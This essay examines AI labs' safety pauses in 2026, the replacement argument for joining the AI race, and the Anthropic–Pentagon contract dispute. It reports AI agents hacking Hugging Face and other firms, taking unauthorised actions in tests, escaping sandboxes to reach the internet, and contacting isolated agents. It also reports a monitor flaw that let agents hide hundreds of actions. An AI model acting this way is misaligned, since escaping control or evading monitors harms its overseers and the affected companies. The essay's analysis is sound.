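Companies have also written down when they would hold back. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. OpenAI made its own commitments in its *Preparedness Framework*, which covers dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Both companies later changed these commitments to take competition into account.

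In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision allowing it to relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

This provision applies the replacement argument to safeguards. If a criminal can already get help with an attack from a rival's model, the argument goes, a refusal by OpenAI's model protects nobody, but this holds only if the rival's model is as capable and as easy to obtain. The provision also gives the least careful developer some influence over other developers' standards. If three companies each promised only to stay somewhat safer than the most careless developer, a single reckless release could lead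 all three to lower their standards.

Anthropic withdrew its pledge in February 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace.

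Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of the policy, told Time magazine that Anthropic seemed to be moving into "triage mode". He also worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. The new condition may hardly ever apply. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could usually say its lead was too small.

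Neither Anthropic's old pledge nor its new policy was a good guide to what the company would do. It paused some training within six months of adopting the new policy, which did not require it to pause.

### Two companies pause in one summer

In August 2026 OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down: its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes four restrictions:

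- Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly.
- For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, on the latest models that it meant to release.
- It put its largest planned run of this kind on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones.
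- Many projects that involved Astra had to wait until OpenAI had moved them to more secure systems. It moved safety and alignment work first.

OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research. It may lose more work to continuing monitoring than to the pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for a new system that checks models for signs of misbehaviour. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored work requires. With a fixed number of chips, OpenAI could do only about 83% (100/120) as much of that work as before. Over a year, it would lose about two months of that work, compared with two weeks from the pause. It could avoid the loss by buying more chips or making the monitoring use less computing power.

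The episode also tested OpenAI's framework, which requires the company to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI let some work on Astra continue under stricter controls. It also announced that it would rewrite the framework, most of which dated from when such dangers were theoretical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented the changes as part of a broader tightening of standards. The new rules may well be stricter, but they don't bind OpenAI very firmly if it can rewrite them when they first become burdensome.

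Anthropic published a 186-page report four days before OpenAI announced its two-week pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the report's safeguards.

At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training. According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), the pause lasted several weeks and followed two incidents that Anthropic had reported in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. If the pause began soon after the incidents, some of Anthropic's training had already stopped when the company said that no pause was necessary. The two statements are compatible because the pause covered only some training, but a rival who relied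 on the earlier statement would have misjudged how fast Anthropic was moving.

Neither company suffered visible commercial damage. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand was so high by 11 September that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 the same month, and it was a strong contender for the best model available.

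The shortage has led to a less flattering interpretation of OpenAI's caution. Altman was talking to staff about a voluntary pause with other labs around the time his company ran short of computing power. A company in that position gives up less by pausing training if it can use the same chips to serve customers. This could help explain OpenAI's interest in a joint pause in September, but it doesn't explain the August pause well, since that came before customers had Astra.

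OpenAI also needed to keep its staff. Its heads of ethics and safety systems had recently left, along with other senior people. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, and that without a pause more of its researchers would leave. If he is right, competition for researchers pushed OpenAI towards restraint, which fits Amodei's idea of a race to the top.

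### Eleven days in September

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time the company stopped both training and internal use of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October but did not say so until 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

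OpenAI used the pause to test its own defences by having teams of AI agents try to escape from the restricted environments where it trains and tests models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, some of the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found ways to communicate with agents OpenAI had isolated them from. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, and attackers could have exploited it against other organisations too. OpenAI said that it fixed the weaknesses before it resumed training, and that agents had found no trivial way to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them.

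This is good evidence that a short pause can make a company safer. OpenAI could have run the same tests without stopping, but its most capable models would have kept working in systems with many flaws. Eleven days were not enough to resolve every concern. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, described further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

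Other companies kept releasing models. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in the first days of the pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026). Neither launch shows that a rival took advantage of OpenAI's pause, because both companies must have trained these models well before it began. A rival responding to the pause would run a larger training run or start on its next model earlier, and outsiders might not see the result for months.

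News then broke on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised concerns and that the company spoke of balancing the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. This was a larger commercial sacrifice than a pause in training, since OpenAI had already paid to develop the model. But the decision also protected the business, because companies that let an AI agent into their systems will not want one that ignores the limits they set. OpenAI still forecast fast growth to investors in October, so it evidently did not expect its delays to prevent that growth.

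Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Before he said this, Meta had disclosed in August that its Muse AI broke into another company after a contractor's mistake gave it internet access during a test. Zuckerberg cited the delay while implying that the industry did not need to slow down together. His position is consistent if he thinks each company can judge its own models well enough, but it doesn't protect against a company that judges badly.

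### A delay without an incident

After the summer pauses, Nolan reports, a well-known commentator who goes by Roon wrote that the companies should act "proactively" next time, before they lost control of anything. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was doing so by postponing pretraining of its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, when it learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data.

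Amodei said Anthropic paused because it had decided to require better security and alignment than it had at the time, not because of an incident or a credible concern about one. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he called six weeks "very substantial" and put America's lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months. By those figures, a leading American company would give up about an eighth to a quarter of its lead over China if the pause delayed its finished model by the full six weeks.

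Anthropic will probably lose less time than that, because it did not stop its smaller research projects. Amodei expects them to make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). But Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety, security and related teams, and more than 100 other employees were due to follow. Unlike a late start, these moves keep slowing capability research for as long as those people stay in their new jobs. The company said it had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems.

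The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that Anthropic postponed full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused general release of new ones. The company will apply its 14-day version of Amodei's speed limit to each model that advances the frontier, and may lengthen the wait over time.

For now, the 14-day wait will make little difference. In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as they would without help from AI. Even if all of that speedup came from one new model, the wait would set progress back by only about a week, and the next model will probably add less. The rule matters more as a habit that Anthropic could extend if AI took over most of the research.

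Investors did not rush to sell after the announcement, but one morning of trading is poor evidence of anything more, particularly for a company that had been on the stock market for less than two weeks. Anthropic's shares were up about 8%, at $98.85, in early trading that day. They had already fallen by more than a quarter before Amodei announced any delay, from $111.50 when they opened on 19 November to below $83 the following week. Other news or a general rise in the market could explain an increase of 8%. Investors could also have liked the delay itself, if they thought it made a disastrous accident less likely. Customers had even less time to react, and a delay to pretraining does not affect them until the next model is late.

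OpenAI published its own essay later the same day. It proposed shared limits, but OpenAI did not match Anthropic's delay, and its own September pause had ended two months earlier. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI complained that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI calling shared standards essential for protecting cautious companies from a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic had just accepted such a disadvantage, which gave OpenAI a chance to reciprocate.

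### The cases compared

| Case | Trigger | What the company gave up | What rivals did | Company's position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, LaMDA, 2021–23 | Worries about safety, fairness and reputation | Public release, for almost two years | OpenAI launched ChatGPT | Lost the lead, later caught up |
| Anthropic, first Claude, 2022–23 | Fear of speeding up the race | Public release, for about a year | OpenAI launched ChatGPT | Lost a head start, later earned more than OpenAI |
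| OpenAI, GPT-4, 2022–23 | Planned testing | Release, for about six months | None had an equal model ready | Led for about a year |
| OpenAI, open model, 2025 | Further safety tests | Release, for about a month | Moonshot unveiled Kimi K2 | No clear effect |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Hugging Face attack and Astra's abilities | Some training for two weeks, other work for longer | Anthropic said that it needed no pause | More demand for Astra than it could serve |
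| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Two incidents during tests | Some training, for several weeks | OpenAI also paused | Released a leading model in September |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | A model reached the internet | Training and internal use of its best models, for 11 days | Anthropic and Google brought out new models | Still expected fast growth |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | A release planned for October | No clear response | Still expected fast growth |
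| Meta, Muse, 2026 | Safety and security concerns | A release, for an unclear period | No clear response | Unclear |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Higher safety standard, no incident | Pretraining for at least six weeks, plus some releases | OpenAI proposed shared limits | Shares rose that morning; too early to judge |

All three pauses between July and September 2026 followed incidents, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 after seeing the model misbehave. An airline does not need unusual principles to ground its planes after a crash, since flying on could bring more deaths, lawsuits and empty seats. An AI company that kept training agents after they had broken into other firms might also have soon faced angry customers and regulators. The pauses show that a leading company can choose to stop for a few weeks, but they are weaker evidence that its leaders would accept a serious loss to protect other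 people.

There is also little evidence that one company's restraint will lead others to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused during the summer, but each was dealing with its own incident. In 2022, OpenAI launched ChatGPT while Anthropic was holding Claude back, although OpenAI may not have known how good Claude was.

Secrecy makes it harder for companies to respond to one another. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their summer pauses only after weeks of restrictions. In October, OpenAI had been training again for 22 days before it said so. A rival trying to match OpenAI's slowdown would have stayed slow for three weeks too long. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain a joint slowdown only if each finds out soon enough when the other speeds up. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its August pause, its chief scientist,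 Pachocki, called for tools to coordinate pacing across labs and countries. The companies could begin without new tools by announcing when each pause starts and ends.

### Principle or prudence

A company that slows down acts from prudence if it does so because this is best for the company, and from principle if its leaders would do so even if it seriously hurt the company. Most of these decisions are consistent with either motive. The difference matters because a company acting only from prudence will stay cautious only while caution benefits it. It may stop being cautious when the danger falls mostly on outsiders, or when a rival is about to take its customers.

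Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. Its decision in 2022 is the best available evidence for this. No incident forced that decision, and the company was small and could not know that it would recover. But Anthropic had not yet built a business around Claude, so its leaders may have underestimated what they were giving up.

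The November delay is harder to judge. Unlike the summer's pauses, it was not a response to an incident. But Anthropic announced it 11 days after selling its shares, so the news could not lower the sale price. The delay also strengthens Amodei's case for a law that would bind his competitors, and better security protects valuable models from theft. Anthropic's delay was 14 days, while Amodei wants 60 to 90 for every company, which suggests how far Anthropic is willing to go alone. Executives would act this way if they thought a longer wait was right but feasible only if rivals waited too. They would also do so if they wanted credit for a small sacrifice.

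Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down. Predictable rules would also help outsiders judge a company's motives. If a company states in advance what it must achieve before it resumes, outsiders can check whether it met that condition first. Otherwise, it can resume whenever waiting becomes expensive and say that it is now satisfied. Freedman expects how long these efforts last to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally.

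Records of how the company used its computing power would also help. If it used the chips from a paused training run to serve paying customers, it may have lost very little by pausing, but if it left them idle or gave them to safety research, it made a real sacrifice. Evaluators working inside the company could find this out and publish the answer if the company let them.

Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its security and safety by January. Suppose a rival releases a clearly better model in December and Anthropic's customers begin to leave. If Anthropic then misses its own standard and keeps waiting, that would be much stronger evidence that it acts on principle than anything its leaders have written. If it starts on time, outsiders would need to know what standard it set in November and whether it met that standard.

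## Whether someone else would do it anyway, and whether that excuses taking part

According to the replacement argument, refusing to build frontier AI changes nothing because someone else would build it. The argument combines a factual claim, that another person or company would do the same work at about the same time and in about the same way, with a moral claim, that this makes the work acceptable. The factual claim is not enough to establish the moral one. Few people would excuse a burglar for emptying an unlocked house, even if he was certain that another burglar would have done it by morning.

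### How replaceable an engineer is

Suppose an AI company wants to hire an engineer who would do 100 units of work a year, and the next candidate would do 95. If she turns the job down and he starts on the day she would have, the company loses only 5 units a year. If it takes three months longer to hire him, the company loses about 24 more in the first year.

Suppose the second candidate leaves a rival AI company, which replaces him with someone from outside the industry who does 90 units of work. The two companies would have had 195 units between them and now have 185. The industry has lost 10 units, the difference between what the engineer who refused would have done and what the last person hired does.

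When fewer people are willing to do a job, employers have to offer higher pay, which attracts some new applicants but also leads employers to hire slightly fewer people. If employers and applicants respond equally strongly to pay, one refusal reduces employment by half a job. The person who refuses is fully replaced only if employers will pay any salary or the supply of equally good applicants is endless. AI companies have reportedly offered a few researchers more than $100 million each. They would be unlikely to do so if candidates who were nearly as good were available for a tenth of that amount.

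These calculations leave out differences in how people do the same job. If an engineer who would have reported a dangerous flaw refuses to take part, her replacement may ignore the flaw, which would make the product less safe.

### How replaceable a leading company is

If a leading company pauses, it delays the frontier by the length of the pause or of its lead over the nearest rival, whichever is shorter. Suppose its lead is three months, which is longer than most leading companies have recently kept. If it pauses for one month, the delay is one month. If it stops for good, the rival reaches each level of capability three months after the leader would have.

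The table shows when the rival would reach a capability that the leader would have reached in 24 months, assuming the rival keeps moving at the same speed.

| Rival's speed after the leader stops | Rival arrives after | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 10% slower | 30 months | 6 months |
| Unchanged | 27 months | 3 months |
| 10% faster | 24.5 months | About two weeks |
| 12.5% faster | 24 months | None |

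The rival might speed up because it wins the leader's customers and hires its staff. Or it might slow down because it no longer has a leader to copy or fear. In Gan's model, rivals slow down when one lab does. The withdrawal could therefore cause a delay of half a year or none at all, depending on how the rival responds, which nobody has measured.

The rival would also take over the leader's influence on safety practice. Suppose the leader's model would have a 5% chance of causing a disaster and the rival's would have an 8% chance. The leader's withdrawal reduces the danger only if the rival, or safety researchers elsewhere, can use the extra three months to cut that 8% by more than three percentage points.

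People who defend staying in the race often say both that someone else would do the same work and that someone else would do it worse. The first claim implies that it makes no difference whether the company takes part, but the second implies that it makes an important difference. A company that relies on the second claim has to show that it is more careful than its likely replacement.

### Google leaves Project Maven

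In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, a programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone video. Google worked on it under a contract that ran until March 2019. After thousands of its employees protested in 2018, the company said it would not renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons.

The programme continued. Business Insider reported in December 2019 that Palantir, a data-analysis company, had taken over Google's work, but the report left unclear who did which part or on what terms. Palantir now sells the Maven Smart System, battlefield software that grew out of the programme. According to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, the US military and NATO use it, and on 27 November 2026 Poland agreed to buy it for about $300 million over five years.

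Google's refusal may have delayed the programme, but it did not end it. The company dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025, and in 2026 it was among the companies that replaced Anthropic.

### Anthropic refuses two uses

In July 2025, the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic* (Valinsky, 2026) reports that Claude was for a time the only AI model on the department's classified network. The military used Claude largely through Palantir's Maven platform, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Anthropic had therefore become a supplier to the successor of the programme that Google left.

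The department then insisted on using Claude for any lawful purpose. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. He argued that some mass surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI, since the government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. He did not reject such weapons in principle, but thought current AI too unreliable for them.

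Amodei wrote that the department had threatened to drop Anthropic, label it a supply-chain risk and use emergency powers to force it to remove the restrictions. He promised a smooth handover if the department chose another supplier. After Anthropic received the label, *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) offered to keep supplying models at nominal cost during the transition. Anthropic refused to take part in two uses but did not try to stop another supplier from replacing it.

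OpenAI reached its agreement with the department on 27 February, the day after Amodei refused. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces the main terms, including wording on surveillance added on 2 March.

| | Anthropic's conditions | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | All uses except two | "All lawful purposes" |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even where it is legal | No intentional surveillance, including with personal data bought from companies |
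| Autonomous weapons | None that are fully autonomous, until AI is reliable and proper safeguards exist | AI may not direct weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| Technical limits | Not specified in Amodei's statements | OpenAI runs the models in the cloud, with its own safety systems and staff involved |

OpenAI's wording on weapons is weaker on paper. Senator Elizabeth Warren notes that no law bans the department from using lethal autonomous weapons, and the department writes its own policy. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen it. It also says that such weapons would need a model running on the device, which the agreement does not allow. OpenAI's wording on surveillance comes much closer to what Amodei wanted. It covers purchased data, the gap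 he had pointed out four days earlier. Anthropic's refusal may have helped produce that clause, though OpenAI says only that it wanted to make its principles clear.

In May the Department of War announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use" and gives few other terms. According to TechSpot, several of the companies said their technology would not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In July Warren (2026) complained to the defense secretary that the department had given Congress no details of the contracts, and asked whether it had offered any of the eight companies terms it had refused Anthropic. Outsiders therefore cannot tell to what extent the replacements agreed to do what Anthropic had refused to do.

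### How fast the replacements came

Emil Michael, the official in charge of the change, said the department had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He expected to finish within the month. Replacing Anthropic thus took about seven months, and its rivals already had capable models when the work began.

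The quality of the replacements is less clear. In the spring, Pentagon staff and contractors told Reuters they thought Anthropic's tools were better than the alternatives, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. Michael said in September that military users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better. He had an interest in saying so, but OpenAI had also released better models in the meantime.

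The refusal also made the next company that refuses easier to replace. Republic World reports that newer AI companies said the military had cut the time needed to approve their products for secret networks from at least 18 months to under three. Michael said relying on one model had been a mistake. If one of the eight suppliers now objects to some use, the department can turn to the other seven.

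Anthropic lost more than the contract by refusing. The government told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defense contractors from any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In August the same court found that one of two designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). But in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The judges found it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic asked the full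 court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The company still grew fast enough to list its shares in November, so even a refusal that the government punished did not ruin it.

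Both refusals were about how a customer could use existing AI. A company that declined to build a more capable model would be harder to replace if no rival could build one yet.

### What people do when they are not decisive

Experiments can test whether people behave worse when someone else would cause the harm anyway. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people in Germany €10 to let a mouse be killed. The mice were healthy, but laboratories no longer needed them and would otherwise have killed them. If a participant refused the money, the researchers paid for the mouse to live out its life.

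Of those who decided alone, 46% took the money. In a second version, a seller who had been given a mouse bargained with a buyer over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they made a deal. Here 72% of sellers agreed to a deal that gave them €10 or less. In a market with nine sellers and seven buyers, 76% did.

The replacement argument explains little of this increase. The rate had already risen to 72% when a seller faced a single buyer and could save the mouse by refusing. Only in the larger market could a buyer go to another seller, and that added just four points. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir found a similar gap but traced it to repetition rather than to markets. The traders had faced the choice repeatedly, while the people deciding alone had faced it once. AI companies also face much the same choice with each new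 model.

Falk, Szech and Thomas Neuber tested replacement more directly in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). They put people in groups of eight, and if even one member took the money, eight mice died. If each of the other seven takes the money 46% of the time, the chance that all seven refuse is about 1.3%. One person's refusal then saves a tenth of a mouse on average (8 × 0.013), compared with a whole mouse for someone deciding alone. More people took the money in these groups than when they decided alone, and those who thought they were unlikely to be decisive were more likely to take it. But a substantial minority turned it down, although refusing would almost certainly save no mice.

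Bartling and Özdemir found in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2023) that people were more likely to commit a selfish act if someone else could do so in their place, but only when they didn't share a norm that the act was wrong. Biologists largely agree that cloning a human would be wrong, but AI researchers disagree about whether building more capable models is, so the finding suggests that the excuse has a strong influence in AI.

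The result of any single experiment may depend on its design. For *Competition and Moral Behavior* (2023), Christoph Huber, Anna Dreber and colleagues invited research teams to propose ways of testing whether competition makes people behave less morally. They ran 45 of the designs online with 18,123 participants. On average, competition made behavior slightly less moral, by a little under a tenth of a standard deviation. If half of the participants would have behaved well without competition, an effect of that size would reduce the share to about 47%. The results also varied a great deal between designs, more than chance alone would explain.

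Laboratory experiments can show that a single factor, such as whether a person's choice is decisive, changes what people do. But their stakes are tiny compared with those at an AI company, so they cannot show how large the effect would be for someone offered millions of dollars to work on a technology that might kill everyone. Experimenters also tell participants exactly what happens if they refuse, while an AI engineer has to guess, and it is convenient to guess that someone else would do the work.

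Competition can also push firms into unethical conduct without changing anyone's moral views. In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004), the economist Andrei Shleifer explained that a firm that hires children at low wages can cut its prices and take customers from competitors that refuse to use child labour. He argued that critics often blame greed for conduct that competition has produced. But he expected competition to improve ethics in the long run, because it makes societies richer and richer people are more willing to pay for good conduct. That improvement takes decades, so it would help little if the danger from AI arrives within a few years.

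### If the replacement would be complete

Suppose it is true that someone else would do exactly the same work. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined an even harder case in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George is a chemist in poor health who cannot find work. His wife has to support the family, which strains them and their small children. An older colleague offers to get him a well-paid job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that if George refuses, the job will go to another chemist, who will pursue the research with more zeal.

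Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one with the best overall consequences, so they would tell George to take the job, because his family would gain and the weapons would probably arrive later. Williams objected that people have a special responsibility for their own actions, and that morality should not require George to drop the convictions he has built his life around whenever another person's plans make that useful.

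The founders of Anthropic reasoned much like the older colleague. If Williams is right, an engineer may turn down a job there without having to prove that refusing would make AI safer. But Williams did not think personal integrity always outweighs the consequences. In his other example, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth, and Williams thought Jim probably should.

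In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred beans. Each bandit plainly harms someone if he takes one villager's whole lunch. If the bandits instead each take one bean from every bowl, no villager notices what any one bandit has done, but all the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that a person who contributes to a divisible harm is responsible for a share of it, even when the share is too small to notice.

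One engineer's share of the harm from AI development can be a small fraction of the total and still be too large to ignore. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5,000 engineers together raise the chance that AI kills all eight billion people by one percentage point. That amounts to 80 million expected deaths, or 16,000 per engineer. If replacements would make up 95% of an engineer's contribution, refusing to take part still prevents 800 expected deaths. The engineer's work might, however, reduce the danger instead.

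Being replaceable is different from making a small contribution. A bandit who refuses to steal saves no beans if a spare bandit is waiting outside the village to take his place. Glover accepted that when an act makes no difference at all, its direct consequences give no reason to avoid it. Refusing might still encourage others to refuse.

Derek Parfit argued against this excuse in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, each shooter can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. The set consists of the acts of the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

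If Anthropic would carry on without OpenAI, and OpenAI without Anthropic, each can say that it is replaceable. But if a disaster would not have happened if they and their leading rivals had all stopped, all of them contributed to it. The excuse is somewhat stronger if new companies or foreign developers would have replaced the whole group. A company that relies on this excuse should therefore explain who would replace all the leading companies, as well as who would replace the company itself.

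William MacAskill drew a more permissive conclusion in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). He argued that someone choosing a career should compare the world in which they take a job with the world in which the next candidate takes it. A banker who gives away much of her salary may do more good than a charity worker, because her replacement at the bank would probably have kept the money. By the same reasoning, an AI engineer could count only the harm that her replacement would not have done. But she would also have to discount the good she does, because even safety researchers can be replaced. In a later article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill and Benjamin Todd advised against seriously harmful jobs in the vast majority of cases, even when the overall benefits seem to outweigh the harm.

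In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young separated responsibility from blame for harms such as homelessness and sweatshop labour, which arise when many people follow accepted rules. She thought it usually misguided to blame each of them for the result, but argued that everyone who helps to sustain the system that produces these harms shares a responsibility to work with others to change it. How much responsibility they have depends on their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to act together. Altman and Amodei have far more responsibility than a new engineer does, because they can negotiate with other companies and governments listen to them.

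For Young, then, being replaceable may excuse an executive for joining the race, but it gives him no reason to leave its rules as they are. Martha Nussbaum, in her foreword to the book, objected that this is too lenient. She argued that someone who has a responsibility to change an unjust structure and does nothing for years eventually deserves blame.

### When refusing costs a great deal

People can also excuse taking part by saying that refusing would have required too great a sacrifice. In doing so they admit that the act was wrong, or at least regrettable, while people who argue that someone else would have done it anyway usually claim to have done nothing wrong.

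Dražen Erdemović took part in shooting prisoners near Srebrenica in 1995, after being told that he would be shot if he refused. The prisoners would almost certainly have died whatever he did. In 1997 the appeals judges of the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia decided, by three votes to two, that such a threat cannot fully excuse killing innocent people, though it can reduce the sentence. The two dissenting judges thought that it could be a complete defence, especially where the victims would have died anyway. Erdemović eventually received a five-year prison sentence.

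AI executives and engineers face much less hardship. It can still help excuse them, but it has to be weighed against the harm they expect to help cause. An engineer who would lose her visa and have to move her family abroad has a partial excuse for staying in a job she thinks is slightly harmful. If she thinks the work could kill millions of people, the same hardship excuses much less. Anthropic's founders can hardly cite personal hardship. Even after giving away what they have pledged, they would have about $4 billion each on average at the price of the share offer. They could cite harm to their staff or the loss of their influence on safety, but those are again arguments about consequences.

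Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, applied the replacement argument to himself. When he left Google in 2023, he told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work. He consoled himself with what he called the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

The claim that someone else would have done Hinton's work is at least partly true. His team made its breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, and a group in Switzerland had already won contests with similar networks in 2011. But Hinton had kept working on neural networks through decades when few others did, and the field might have developed more slowly without him. He also could not easily have argued that stopping would be a great sacrifice, since Google bought his small company for $44 million in 2013, when he was 65 and could have retired.

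Hinton had a better excuse than either. He told the newspaper that he used to think AI wouldn't be smarter than people for 30 to 50 years, or even longer. Someone who reasonably fails to foresee a danger is less to blame for contributing to it. The executives and engineers who publicly warned about the danger in 2026 cannot use that excuse for the models they build next.

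## What individuals inside a company can change

How much blame an executive or an engineer deserves depends partly on what that person could have changed. If anyone in Altman's job would have made the same decisions, it makes little difference who has the job. Management researchers have tried for more than fifty years to measure how much a company's leader matters, though they have mostly looked at profits.

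### How much a chief executive matters

Profits differ between firms and from year to year, and researchers divide these differences among the calendar year, the industry, the firm and its leader. Suppose firms earn 5% on their assets on average over a long period, and one firm earns 12% in a particular year:

- The economy did well that year, so firms in general earned 1 point more than usual.
- Firms in this industry usually earn 2 points more than others.
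- This firm usually earns 1 point more than its industry.
- Under its present chief executive, it has earned 2 points more than it usually does.

These bring the total to 11%, and the last percentage point remains unexplained. Researchers repeat the exercise for thousands of firms and years, then work out how much of the total variance (the average squared distance from the overall mean) is associated with each factor. The most common method adds the chief executive last and credits them only with variance that the other factors cannot explain.

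Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor began this line of research with *Leadership and Organizational Performance* (1972), a study of 167 large companies over 20 years. Leaders accounted for about 7% of the variance in both sales and earnings, but about 15% of the variance in profit margins. The effect was larger in fast-growing industries, which is relevant to AI.

*Has the “CEO Effect” Increased in Recent Decades?* (Quigley and Hambrick, 2015) applied the method to 1,015 American firms over 60 years. The table shows how the paper divided the variance in return on sales (profit as a share of revenue).

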